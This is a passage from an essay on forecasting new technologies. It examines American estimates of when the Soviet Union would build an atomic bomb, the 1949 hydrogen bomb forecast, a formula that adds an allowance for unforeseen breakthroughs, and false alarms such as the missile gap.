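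Groves and the Interim Committee heard the same testimony. The committee concluded that the United States was three to ten years ahead, while Groves, in Houghton's account, grew more confident of a much longer estimate. A DuPont official had already told him by telephone that the Soviets would not "live long enough to build one of these things."

### Groves's three ranges

Groves's three ranges in the autumn of 1945 differ less than they seem to. In September he told a War Department meeting that the Soviets would need three years for the science and five for the industrial problems if they made a major effort, or seven to ten years at a peacetime pace. In October he told a House committee that a country would need 5 to 20 years, depending on how hard it tried and how openly it worked. In November he told the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) that a country working in complete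 secrecy would take 15 to 20 years, more likely 20. A country that worked openly, with a great deal of help from the United States, England and Switzerland, would take five to seven.

He did not mention a country that worked in secret and took American help without asking, which is what the Soviet Union did.

Senator Brien McMahon, the committee's chairman, asked whether the figures were a pure guess. Groves replied that they were his guess, based on "my knowledge of what it took us", and that nobody else had a better basis for guessing. He added that the true figure might be 40 to 50 years. People who knew some of these countries had told him that those countries might never build a bomb, because nobody there would have the courage to make the necessary mistakes.

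His estimate later became even longer. In November 1945 he said a country could have a bomb in five to seven years with American help, which he defined to include exact designs and specifications. In June 1948 he wrote in the Saturday Evening Post that the Soviets would have needed at least ten years even if the United States had sent them complete blueprints on the day Japan surrendered. To support this, he calculated that the blueprints for Oak Ridge's uranium plants would weigh more than 230 tons.

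### The CIA's dates

The CIA's analysts gave an earliest date in every major estimate, and the test came before all of them.

| Date of estimate | Earliest date | Most probable date | Earliest date compared with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | None; between 1950 and 1953 | At least 4 months late |
| June 1947 | January 1950, an "absolute lower limit" | None | 4 months late |
| December 1947 | 1951, "almost certain" | None; doubtful before 1953 | At least 16 months late |
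| July 1948 | Mid-1950, "remotely possible" | Mid-1953 | About 10 months late |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 | About 10 months late |

The analysts began with a four-year range and a warning that any estimate was "at best educated guesswork". Over the next three years, they narrowed the range to a single most probable date at its far end. As Steury puts it, the projections became more precise but less accurate. The true error is slightly larger than the table shows, because in July 1948 the analysts were forecasting when the first bomb would be completed, which has to happen before a test.

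The last estimate in the table came out five days before the test. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the test, the CIA issued another paper that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. American scientists were already examining radioactive debris from the explosion. At a hearing in October, the CIA's director, Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee that the error was only "a few months". McMahon, who also chaired this committee, then read out the mid-1953 estimate (Burr 2009).

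Hillenkoetter measured the error from the earliest date, mid-1950, and McMahon measured it from the most probable date, which was nearly four years late. The analysts had attached no probabilities to either date, so each man could pick the one that suited him. The earliest date is still a poor defence of the estimate, because if the analysts thought a bomb by mid-1950 only remotely possible, they must have thought one in August 1949 close to impossible.

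### The start date and the American interval

In June 1947 the analysts had arrived at their estimate of January 1950 by assuming that a Soviet pilot reactor had only just started running, then adding the time the United States had taken to get from its first reactor to its first test. Lowenhaupt, one of the analysts, writes in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* that they later learned the first Soviet reactor had started in Moscow on Christmas Day 1946. Adding the American interval to that date gives early August 1949, three weeks before the actual Soviet test.

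Steury blames the failure partly on the analysts' use of an American timetable. But that timetable was almost exactly right for the stage from starting a pilot reactor to testing a bomb, which took the Soviets 978 days and the Americans 957. The analysts had the start date wrong. They later guessed that the pilot reactor had started in mid- to late 1947, which, with the American interval, would have put the first test in the first eight months of 1950, in line with their new earliest date of mid-1950. The close match may be partly luck, since the Soviets gained time from spies and from knowing that a bomb would work, but lost time because of poor ore and a ruined economy.

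The analysts assumed that the Soviets would work as fast as the Americans had, and called this the "worst case". It would have been the worst case only if the Soviets could not work faster and did not yet have a reactor, but they already had one when the analysts wrote this.

### Uranium reserves

The most probable date, mid-1953, was three years later than the earliest one. Steury attributes much of the expected delay to the analysts' belief that the Soviets were short of uranium and equipment. The United States had access to ore that was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore was often only 1 to 2% uranium. An Anglo-American trust had bought up foreign supplies, and from April 1946 export controls covered uranium-processing equipment. The analysts relied on prewar geological surveys to estimate the amount of ore inside the Soviet Union, and they had no direct evidence of the deposits in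 the Urals that the Soviets were already using by 1946.

In June 1947 the analysts estimated that the Soviets had 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and another 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves. These figures were too low, but even they gave more reason to expect a small stockpile than a late first bomb. In 1949 the analysts estimated that a ton of uranium in a reactor would yield 200 to 400 grams of plutonium. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, which would take 15 to 30 tons of uranium to produce at that yield. Filling a Hanford-type reactor took about 100 tons of uranium, and the oxide in hand contained more than 400 tons.

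In July 1948 the CIA raised its forecast of the Soviet stockpile, citing its analysts' conclusion that Soviet reserves were larger than they had thought. The analysts did not connect this conclusion with the date of the first Soviet bomb.

After the test, Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, complained that the estimates of Soviet ore had rested entirely on geological reasoning. His criticism was fair for the stockpile forecast and the 1953 date, but it does not explain the mistake about when the first reactor started. The uranium shortage was also real, and Gordin lists it among the things that slowed the Soviet project most.

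### Calcium from Bitterfeld

The analysts had evidence that their ore figures were too low. In December 1946, a chemical engineer from a former I. G. Farben works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the works had begun making 500 kg of metallic calcium a day for the Soviets. Calcium can turn uranium compounds into the uranium metal that a reactor needs. By mid-January 1947, the analysts had learned that the Soviets required 30 tons of calcium a month and that the works would have to distil the calcium to make it pure enough.

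No ordinary industry needed so much pure calcium. During the war, Bitterfeld had made about 5 tons a month of less pure calcium for radio tubes, and American firms made only 3 to 5 tons a year for non-atomic purposes. In the summer of 1947, an agent at Bitterfeld supplied papers for three rail cars of calcium bound for Elektrostal, a town near Moscow where German specialists were making uranium metal for the Soviets. By the end of the year, an American laboratory had analysed samples and found the calcium pure enough for atomic work.

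Steury's later account makes the contrast somewhat sharper than Lowenhaupt's original does. Steury writes that Bitterfeld was already shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month in January 1947, and that the United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year in total. Lowenhaupt writes that the Soviets required 30 tons, and his American figure excludes calcium for atomic work.

Lowenhaupt explains in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* that 30 tons of calcium was enough to make 60 tons of uranium metal. At 60 tons a month, the Soviets would have used up their estimated reserves of 2,200 tons in about three years. Either they had ordered much more calcium than they could use, or they had more ore than the analysts thought. In June 1947 the analysts wrote that the amount of calcium suggested two large plutonium reactors, but that the estimated reserves could not support a project of that size. They added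 that the Soviet programme was not going well. Lowenhaupt called it "hubris" that nobody had considered that the Soviets might know what they were doing and that the ore estimate might be low.

Lowenhaupt describes the analysts using the calcium evidence in their estimates throughout 1948 and 1949 and repeatedly finding that it conflicted with the ore figures, although Burr says that they failed to consider it. By mid-1949 the Soviets had 680 tons of distilled calcium, enough to make 1,500 tons of uranium, but the ore estimate allowed for only 850 tons of uranium, or 1,320 at most. The analysts relied on the ore estimate and assumed one large reactor instead of two. Steury suggests that they trusted a geological survey more than reports from agents because most of them were scientists used to hard data.

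If the analysts had believed the calcium figures, they would have raised their forecast of the stockpile but not necessarily changed their forecast date for the first bomb. Another clue from Bitterfeld did bear on the date. In November 1946 the Soviets sent the works theoretical limits on impurities, and in February 1947 they replaced them with more realistic ones. Lowenhaupt later concluded that the Soviets could do so because the Moscow reactor had started in between. At the time, the analysts thought the new limits came from tests on a small model that could not sustain a chain reaction, so they missed the evidence that would have corrected their start date.

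### Spies, Stalin and the American example

Espionage is the best-known explanation for the failure. Burr and Ord both estimate that it saved the Soviets a year or two, so without it the test would have come between August 1950 and August 1951. The CIA's earliest date would then have been correct and the British date about right, but the mid-1953 estimate would still have been two to three years late, and Groves's range for a secret programme at least nine years late. Espionage can therefore account for the CIA's missed lower limit but explains much less of the larger errors.

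The CIA had considered espionage but dismissed it, and until at least 1950 its analysts believed that the Soviets had gained nothing from their agents in the American project. At the hearing in October 1949, Senator Edwin Johnson asked how the Soviets had found the best way to do the job without some assistance, and Hillenkoetter responded by praising Soviet science. A few months later the British arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos and passed its secrets to the Soviets.

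Gordin puts more weight on Stalin's role. Groves had judged that the devastated Soviet economy could not build a nuclear industry under normal conditions. But Stalin could take what the project needed from a poor civilian population, and he stripped Central and Eastern Europe of industrial plant. McMahon had raised much the same objection in 1945. When Groves told him that any country would have to consider what such a project did to its economy, McMahon recalled an American financial attaché who had said there would be no war because Hitler could not afford one.

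The CIA's memorandum of July 1948 reported that in the summer of 1947 "the highest Soviet authority" had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress. This fitted the CIA's view that the project was behind schedule, but it was also evidence that Stalin was watching the project closely and wanted it to go faster. The memorandum still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

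The Soviets had also started earlier than the Americans supposed. CIA analysts thought the Soviets had no coordinated plan in August 1945 and did not decide to go ahead until around January 1946. Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* describes a later study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation working for the US Air Force, which found that Soviet atomic work had begun at about the same time as the American work and had continued through most of the war. RAND's two researchers took most of their information from Soviet scientific journals in the Library of Congress. Such an early start makes a working reactor at the end of 1946 much less surprising.

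American experience misled the analysts most when they used it to explain away evidence. In a State Department note accompanying the estimate of 1 July 1949, Gordon Arneson mentioned evidence that the Soviets had completed a chemical plant, apparently for extracting plutonium. Such a plant is useful only after a reactor has made plutonium to extract. Arneson wrote that the evidence might be wrong, or that the Soviets might have built the plant before they had anything to put through it, "as we did during the war". The estimate still gave mid-1950 as the earliest date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviets tested their first one eight weeks later.

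According to Arneson's note, the analysts had definite proof of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water but not even a rumour of graphite pure enough for a reactor. They reasoned that the Soviets could not have a bomb before mid-1951 if they were relying on heavy water alone. The first Soviet production reactor in fact used graphite. The Bitterfeld calcium was evidence of this, because the Soviets were demanding a purity needed for a graphite reactor but not for a heavy-water one. Lowenhaupt thought the analysts missed this clue because they expected the Soviets, like the Americans, to use equally pure uranium in both types of reactor.

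Arneson believed that the estimates erred on the side of safety. He wrote that because military planners used them, the estimates were based on the assumption that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems reasonably quickly.

### Secrecy and false agreement

Gordin finds that, among the American forecasters, people with more access to secret information tended to predict later dates, and the less-informed people who predicted earlier ones came closer to the truth, though most of their dates were still too late. Groves knew more about the American project than anyone else and gave the longest estimates, while Szilard and Vandenberg, who knew less, gave shorter ones. The link between access to secrets and later dates is loose. Compton knew as much as almost anyone, but his lower figure of four years matched that of William Laurence, a journalist writing later in 1948. Bethe, who had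 led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, said five years. The comparison includes only about a dozen forecasters, and Groves accounts for much of the difference.

Some of the secrets Groves knew would still have pushed him towards late dates. Unlike most other forecasters, he knew that the Anglo-American trust controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. The figure was correct, but people had hardly looked for uranium before the war, when it was mainly used as a yellow pigment, and later prospecting showed that it was reasonably plentiful. He also knew in detail how hard the American plants had been to build. The extent of Soviet spying suggested an earlier date, and Groves knew more about it than the other forecasters, but Gordin finds no sign that he took it into account.

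Secrecy also kept forecasters from correcting each other. Rules on classified information prevented the intelligence agencies from pooling what they knew, and each could find evidence for the date that suited it. The Air Force, which would deliver American atomic bombs, expected the Soviets to have theirs soon. The Navy expected it to take longer, perhaps, Gordin suggests, because it feared becoming obsolete. (He sees a similar problem today in the private information that AI companies hold.)

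Gordin also observes that people who predicted in 1945 that a Soviet bomb was five years away gave the same figure in 1947 and 1949, so it gradually came to mean five years from whenever they were speaking. Both dates the CIA gave in September 1948 fitted the figure, since mid-1950 was five years after the first American explosions and mid-1953 was about five years ahead.

The similarity of so many estimates reassured both the forecasters and their audience. Gordin argues that it should not have, because the forecasters had reached the number by different and sometimes contradictory reasoning, and often used it to predict different events. Seitz and Bethe had considered each country's incentives, scientists, industry and access to uranium. Vandenberg, who had changed his estimate to five years by April 1946, was predicting how long the "secret" of the bomb would last.

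Agreement among forecasters was weak evidence that they were right, even when they were clearly predicting the same thing. The State, Army and Air Force intelligence offices and the Atomic Energy Commission all endorsed the CIA's memorandum of July 1948, but they were endorsing a single calculation rather than each making their own. The British forecast also relied mainly on a shortage of uranium, and by 1949 the two countries were estimating Soviet uranium mining together.

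The people who kept saying "five years" had no table of probabilities, like the one behind the invented panel's "12 years", to explain why their date kept moving. The CIA's problem was that its date didn't move. In July 1948 it gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb, and it gave the same date in September 1949, despite the calcium figures and signs of a plutonium plant.

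The estimates by Szilard, Seitz and Bethe were within about two years of the test, much closer than Groves's, but Gordin doubts that this was because they understood the problem better. Many physicists thought the secret of the bomb was the physics, which was not especially hard, while Groves thought it was the industry. The obstacles Groves expected, such as short supplies of uranium and worn-out factories, were the ones that delayed the Soviets most. But Stalin could force mining and construction to go faster, but not physics, so in Gordin's view the people who had thought mainly about the physics came closest to the right date.

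## Allowing for unexpected breakthroughs

Forecasters of a new technology often know less about it than the Americans knew about the atomic bomb when they forecast when the Soviet Union would build one. Something that none of the forecasters included can make their predicted dates wrong.

Nuclear history contains three kinds of surprise. Scientists may discover a new phenomenon that makes possible something no known method could do. This can turn a chance close to zero into a serious one. They may also find a new route to a goal they were already pursuing, which can only bring the date forward because the old routes remain open. Or a known obstacle may turn out to be much smaller or larger than they expected, which can move the date in either direction.

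### Fission, plutonium and the centrifuge

Physicists produced fission for four years before anyone recognised it. In 1934 Fermi's team in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and concluded that it had made elements heavier than uranium. Ord notes that Fermi won the 1938 Nobel Prize for this result. The German chemist Ida Noddack suggested the same year as the experiments that the nucleus might instead have broken into large pieces, but she gave no proof and her paper had little influence. When Hahn and Strassmann's result became known in January 1939, Fermi, Joliot and Oppenheimer each thought of a chain reaction within about a week.

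A forecaster who consulted the leading nuclear physicists in 1937 would have found them in agreement, but they agreed because they had all misread the same experiments in the same way. Noddack's paper was a reason to give the possibility a small chance instead of none. Still, hindsight makes it easy to expect too much of the forecaster, because historians remember her suggestion for being right, and nobody has counted the equally unproven suggestions of the 1930s that were wrong.

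Plutonium was a new route to the atomic bomb. In 1940 Szilard was seeking support for a uranium-graphite reactor when the Princeton physicist Louis Turner wrote to him that such a reactor would produce a new element that might itself undergo fission. Szilard later wrote that neither he nor Fermi had thought of this. According to Ord, every country that worked on the bomb had begun designing reactors before anyone there thought of a plutonium bomb. Glenn Seaborg's team at Berkeley isolated plutonium early in 1941 and showed that it did undergo fission.

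Turner's letter gave reactors a second purpose, making bomb material. A forecast based on the Frisch–Peierls memorandum of March 1940 would have depended entirely on isotope separation. In the American program, the uranium-235 route produced fewer bombs than the new plutonium route and, by Ord's estimate, cost about three times as much.

Experts twice misjudged how hard it would be to build a gas centrifuge, which separates isotopes by spinning uranium gas at high speed. In 1941 the National Academy of Sciences committee thought the centrifuge adequate, but American, British and Soviet engineers ran into mechanical trouble and gave it up. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States built centrifuges that worked and were about 50 times more efficient than the other methods. The improvements were fairly minor and used existing techniques, such as balancing the spinning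 tube on a needle and driving it electromagnetically. Ord thinks the American and Soviet wartime teams settled on a basic design too early and then only adjusted its details.

The second misjudgement is more dangerous for a forecaster, because a method everyone has abandoned tends to drop out of the list of known routes. A careful forecaster would keep it on the list and note why people gave it up.

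### The hydrogen bomb

The forecast for the hydrogen bomb came true, but the method behind it failed. The General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists under Oppenheimer that advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, met on 29 and 30 October 1949, two months after the Soviet test. It recommended against an urgent programme to build the weapon, but estimated that an "imaginative and concerted attack" on the problem had "a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years". The members said they could not give a probability for any particular design. Six of them added in an annex that it was "by no means certain" that anyone could develop the weapon at all.

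People on both sides of the argument gave similar odds. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), a memorandum to President Truman that November, also put the chance of making the weapon work at better than even, and the probable minimum development time at three years. Strauss (1949), a commissioner who wanted to go ahead, gave better than 50-50 odds in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*. The commissioners had received the committee's advice before they wrote, so these estimates were not independent.

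The design everyone had in mind is now called the classical Super. A fission bomb would heat part of a mass of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei began to fuse, and the reaction would then spread through the rest. Because deuterium is hard to ignite, starting the reaction required some tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen that has to be made in reactors.

Within a year, calculations had undermined this design. Bethe (1952), in *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program*, describes how Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician at Los Alamos, worked out in 1950 that the Super needed far more tritium than its main advocate, Edward Teller, had estimated. That summer Fermi and Ulam calculated that the reaction would probably not keep going in pure deuterium. Bethe said in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* that he started working on the problem in 1950 mainly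 because he hoped to prove the weapon impossible. Kenneth Ford, a physicist on the project, recalls in the American Physical Society's *Building the H-Bomb* that by early 1951 there were more reasons for pessimism than for optimism.

In the winter of 1950–51 Ulam proposed using the energy of a fission bomb to compress fusion fuel in a separate second stage, which would make the fuel easier to ignite. Teller saw that radiation from the first bomb could do the compressing. Mark Chadwick's *The spark of the Super* (2026) dates their report to 9 March 1951. In September 1951 Los Alamos proposed a full-scale test for November 1952, and the device exploded on the first of that month. Nobody had been able to predict when the idea would come, but once the physicists had it, they correctly forecast the month in which they could test it.

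In March 1952 difficulties appeared in the part of the design that had looked easiest, and the physicists finished a major redesign just in time for a November test. Teller had wanted to test four to six months earlier, but Bethe thought a test that early would very probably have failed.

#### Whether the forecast was right

The committee's forecast was right about the timing. The test came three years after the report, and the first deliverable version followed in March 1954, four years and four months after the report. Both fall within the five years, so the forecast was right whichever one counts as "the weapon". A single success can't show whether the committee chose a good probability, because the outcome is consistent with both 55% and 90%.

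The committee's reasoning is harder to defend. Its report listed what the Super would need, including a supply of tritium, more theory, engineering and tests, but described nothing like the design that worked. Bethe called the invention "largely accidental". Los Alamos had happened to choose a radiation scheme for a smaller test in 1951, which led people to study dense fuel. Ulam had first thought of compression as a way to use less fissile material in ordinary atomic bombs. Bethe believed harder work would probably not have produced the idea sooner.

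But Bethe was writing to rebut the claims that the American programme had been too slow and that the Soviets could have built a hydrogen bomb from what Fuchs had told them in 1946. Both claims are weaker if the key idea was an accident. Chadwick reports that Soviet and British scientists soon made comparable progress independently. This suggests that a strong team could have found the idea, although the later teams had the advantage of knowing that a hydrogen bomb could work. He also quotes Richard Garwin, who helped design the 1952 device, as saying that Teller thought of "something everyone should have known".

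The committee had also declined to tie its estimate to a design and had asked for imagination as well as effort. On a generous reading, it was estimating the chance that many able people would find some way to build the weapon, which they did. The forecast was therefore good enough for a planner who only needed to know whether such a weapon might exist by 1954. It would have misled anyone who used it to decide how much tritium to make or to judge how much Fuchs's information would help the Soviets, because both depended on the method.

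By the autumn of 1950, nearly every calculation had indicated that the Super would not work. A forecaster who counted only known routes would therefore have given very little chance to a hydrogen bomb by the end of 1952. That forecast would have been less accurate than the committee's in 1949, even though the forecaster would have understood the physics better.

### Adding unforeseen routes to a forecast

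Nobody can list unforeseen routes, but a forecaster can still add an allowance for all of them together. Let F₀(t) be the chance that the event has happened by year t through known routes. Let r be the hazard rate of a breakthrough, which here means one that brings the event about by some other route. If r stays constant, the chance that no such breakthrough has come by year t is exp(−rt). The event has failed to happen by year t only if the known routes have not delivered it and no breakthrough has either. If the two are independent, their chances multiply, which gives:

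F(t) = 1 − (1 − F₀(t)) × exp(−rt)

The invented panel forecasts a 5% chance that the known routes will produce the event by year 2. If r is 1% a year, the chance that the event has not happened by then is 0.95 × 0.980, or 93.1%, so the forecast rises to 6.9%. The table gives the results for other years and other values of r. Its last column shows the results if a breakthrough takes two years to lead to the event.

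| By year | Known routes only | r = 0.1% | r = 1% | r = 5% | r = 1%, two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 5.2% | 6.9% | 14.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 20% | 20.4% | 23.9% | 37.7% | 22.4% |
| 10 | 45% | 45.5% | 50.2% | 66.6% | 49.2% |
| 20 | 70% | 70.6% | 75.4% | 89.0% | 74.9% |
| 40 | 90% | 90.4% | 93.3% | 98.6% | 93.2% |

At r = 1%, the cumulative chance is more than a third higher in year 2, about an eighth higher in year 10 and only 4% higher in year 40. The formula adds roughly one percentage point to the hazard rate every year, which is large relative to the 2.5% or so a year from known routes in the first two years, but small relative to the 8.3% in the tenth. The earliest plausible date moves from year 3 to about year 2.5, and the median moves from year 12 to just before year 10. The median moves further because the panel's chances rise slowly between years 10 and 12, so a few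 extra percentage points bring the chance to 50% much sooner.

The delay in the last column matters because turning a discovery into a weapon takes time. The Trinity test came six years and seven months after the discovery of fission, and the 1952 test came twenty months after the Teller–Ulam report. With a two-year delay, allowing for breakthroughs does not change the chance by year 2. A realistic delay removes most of the allowance's effect in the same years when that effect would otherwise be proportionally largest.

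A forecaster can also make two simpler mistakes with the formula. If the panel's members had already raised their figures to allow for the unknown, adding r counts the same surprise twice. The two chances may also not be independent. For example, both known and new routes are more likely to succeed in a well-funded field than in a neglected one. In that case the formula gives too high a figure.

The formula also covers only surprises that bring the date forward, but known routes can fail unexpectedly, as the Super did. If the panel had overlooked a one in four chance that none of the known routes would ever work, the forecaster should cut each of its figures by a quarter before adding r. With r at 1%, the chance by year 2 would rise from the panel's 5% to 5.7%, but the chance by year 10 would fall from 45% to 40%, and the chance by year 40 from 90% to 78%. Allowing for both kinds of surprise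 therefore makes very early and very late dates more likely.

Some models of AI progress also account for breakthroughs. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) treats them as required steps, so each one still missing adds delay. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), the range of dates is wider if progress depends on a few large ideas instead of many small ones.

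### Estimating the rate of breakthroughs

The most extensive attempt to count sudden advances is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). AI Impacts collected 38 historical trends, such as the height of the tallest structure and the speed of a message across the Atlantic, and measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, a new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. The researchers called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years of progress, and robust if they judged it a clear break from the earlier trend.

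*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports 14 large, robust jumps produced by ten events, one of which was the development of nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power. On average, a trend had 0.001 such jumps a year. Setting r to that rate, 0.1%, barely changes the panel's forecast.

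The figure could be too high, because AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. It describes its result as only a loose upper bound for similar trends. The figure could also be too low, because some of the trends cover thousands of years in which few people were trying to improve anything. Nine of the ten events fall between 1858 and 1987. Nine events in 38 trends over about 130 years come to nearly 0.2% per trend per year, and the true rate for that period is higher because many of the trends cover only part of it.

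A larger difficulty is that a jump in a trend may not surprise forecasters. Aircraft had been getting faster for years before 1919, when they first had the range to cross the Atlantic nonstop and broke the speed record for the crossing by a wide margin. Grace thinks that someone watching the trends could have predicted the similar jump from intercontinental missiles in 1957. The Great Eastern, a steamship about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, was some 400 years ahead of its trend if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead on a steeper curve that also fits the data.

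Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, are a better example of a surprise. Physicists thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees Celsius above absolute zero). Experimenters found a superconductor that worked at around that temperature in 1986, and one that worked above 90 kelvin a year later.

A surprise can also happen without a jump in the data. The discovery of fission in 1938 did not change any record, and nuclear weapons appear in the data only in 1945, too late to warn forecasters. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* deliberately excludes cases in which a measure rises from zero for the first time, as often happens with the first test of a new weapon.

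Evidence from ordinary products suggests that the timing of even small advances is hard to predict. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) studied about 1.74 million catalogue records of electronic components. They counted an advance when the best available performance rose by a factor of about 1.26 or more. In 29 capabilities they examined closely, 78% of the episodes of advance lasted a single year. They then tried to forecast the next advance in 204 capabilities, and adding data on competing manufacturers and the range of products did not make the forecasts better than those based on past advances alone. These steps are far smaller than a new kind of weapon, so the study provides evidence about how progress is distributed over time but little evidence about r. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that conceptual breakthroughs in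 AI are also too rare to forecast by extending past trends.

A forecaster could instead count surprises in the field concerned. In the twenty years after James Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932, nuclear physicists produced at least three surprises that opened a way to a bomb: fission, plutonium and the two-stage hydrogen bomb. That is a rate of about 15% a year, roughly 150 times the AI Impacts figure. But the count is badly biased, since people study the nuclear physics of those years because it produced the bomb.

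Waiting does not narrow the range much either. If r were 15%, a field would have only a 5% chance of going twenty years without a breakthrough, so twenty years without one is good evidence against a rate that high. But the chance is 82% if r is 1% and 98% if it is 0.1%, so the same twenty years would be little evidence for one of these lower rates over the other.

Splitting r into parts at least shows people what they disagree about. Suppose a field produces one serious new idea every five years, and one such idea in twenty leads to the event. Then r is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1% a year. A critic can dispute either number, and can check the first against the field's history.

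### Fears without a known route

The obvious objection is that such a term can justify any fear, because nobody can refute a route that nobody has described. An official who wants money for a defence can raise r until the forecast supports it. At r = 5%, for example, the panel's 5% chance by year 2 becomes 14%. If the event did not happen, he would not be embarrassed, since he never said how it would come about. The problem is worst where no known route exists and F₀ is zero. With r at 1%, any weapon that somebody can imagine reaches a 10% chance in ten and a half years, so its earliest plausible date would be about a decade away.

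Base rates imply that r must be far below 1% for a weapon about which people know only that they can imagine it. If each of a hundred imagined weapons had a 1% chance a year of being invented, about 18 of them would exist within twenty years, and history contains nothing like that rate of invention. Only three of AI Impacts' ten events were weapons, and one of those was the Paris Gun, a German cannon of the First World War that could hit Paris from 75 miles away but had little military effect.

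There is also a general reason to expect large jumps to be rare. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that when many partly independent contributions add up to overall progress, their ups and downs tend to cancel out. It allows that a big enough change in a field's basic ideas could make past rates a poor guide to future progress.

Anyone who wants a higher r therefore has to give a reason specific to the technology. The reason could be a newly discovered phenomenon, such as fission in January 1939; a well-funded group searching for a new route, such as Los Alamos in 1950; or a set of partial methods that each lack a single step. Szilard had none of these in 1934.

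The remaining disagreement about r matters more when there is no known route to the technology. In the panel's forecast, raising r from 0.1% to 1% increases the chance by year 2 from 5.2% to 6.9%, which would change few plans. Where no route is known, the same change raises the chance over ten years from 1% to 9.5%, and base rates are too rough to show which figure is closer to the truth. No route to atomic power was known in 1933, when Rutherford dismissed it and Szilard began to worry about it.

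## Forecasts that predicted danger too early

American forecasters expected the first Soviet atomic bomb later than it came. But over the next sixty years, officials and experts warned of dangers that came later than predicted, turned out much smaller or never came. Such a false alarm has four possible explanations, and more than one can apply to the same case.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
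|---|---|
| The forecasters overestimated the capability | Later evidence shows that the weapons, factories or skills were missing, or that people tried and failed |
| The capability existed but nobody chose to use it | The factories and skills were there, and no government or group decided to go ahead |
| The warning changed behaviour | Somebody had started, then stopped because of what others did after the warning |
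| An institution gained from alarm | Forecasts are higher where the forecaster has more to gain, and stay high when the evidence changes |

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009), a review of sixty years of nuclear forecasts, reports that in December American intelligence agencies predicted the Soviets would have up to 500 ICBMs deployed by mid-1961. Politicians began to speak of a "missile gap" in the Soviets' favour.

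By February 1960 the agencies had lowered their forecast, because the Soviets had tested fewer missiles than expected. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), compares the new forecast with the number of launchers that analysts later established.

| Middle of | Agencies' forecast | Air Force forecast | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| 1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 |
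| 1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 38 |
| 1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 91 |

The Soviets had a working ICBM, the SS-6, but it was too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers. The agencies later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and to develop a smaller missile. American analysts did not know this in 1960, and the Soviets' continued testing of the SS-6 suggested that they would deploy many. The analysts based the low end of their forecast on the output of one missile factory and the high end on two. They had also believed Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, when he boasted of mass production in February 1959, but a year later nobody had identified a launch site.

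In June 1961 the analysts admitted that the trends were "at best only dimly seen" and that they were relying heavily on indirect evidence (CIA (1961)). Spies, intercepted communications and photographs soon gave them better evidence. The September estimate, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), lowered the figure for the current Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. That was still too high, because the SS-6 never had more than four launchers at one complex, according to a later estimate also published by the State Department. But the new forecast for mid-1963 was 75 to 125 launchers, which included the true figure of 91.

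The forecasts predicted danger too early mainly because the Soviets chose not to build what the analysts thought they could. The Soviets had shown that they could deploy missiles in quantity. By 1961 they had an estimated 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most within range of Europe. The agencies attributed the choice not to build to the SS-6's design, and American warnings probably had little to do with it.

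The Air Force, which had its own bombers and missiles to pay for, gave the highest forecasts for 1962 and 1963. In September 1961 it still put the Soviet force at about 50 launchers and expected 250 by mid-1963. The Army and Navy preferred the low end of the 1960 range. This pattern would be expected if budgets influenced the estimates. But even the low figure for mid-1961, 140, which the Army and Navy had accepted, was 35 times too high. Institutional interest therefore explains the agencies' disagreement better than it explains their shared error. British analysts had very similar evidence and came closer on ICBMs, though they did poorly on medium-range missiles, so analysts' assumptions mattered a good deal.

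### How many countries would have the bomb

On 21 March 1963 a reporter asked President Kennedy whether he still hoped for a treaty banning nuclear tests. Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that without success there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of 4, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He then spoke of a possible world in the 1970s in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons". He was giving a total and describing what might happen if the talks failed, although Yusuf reports this as 15 to 25 new nuclear states.

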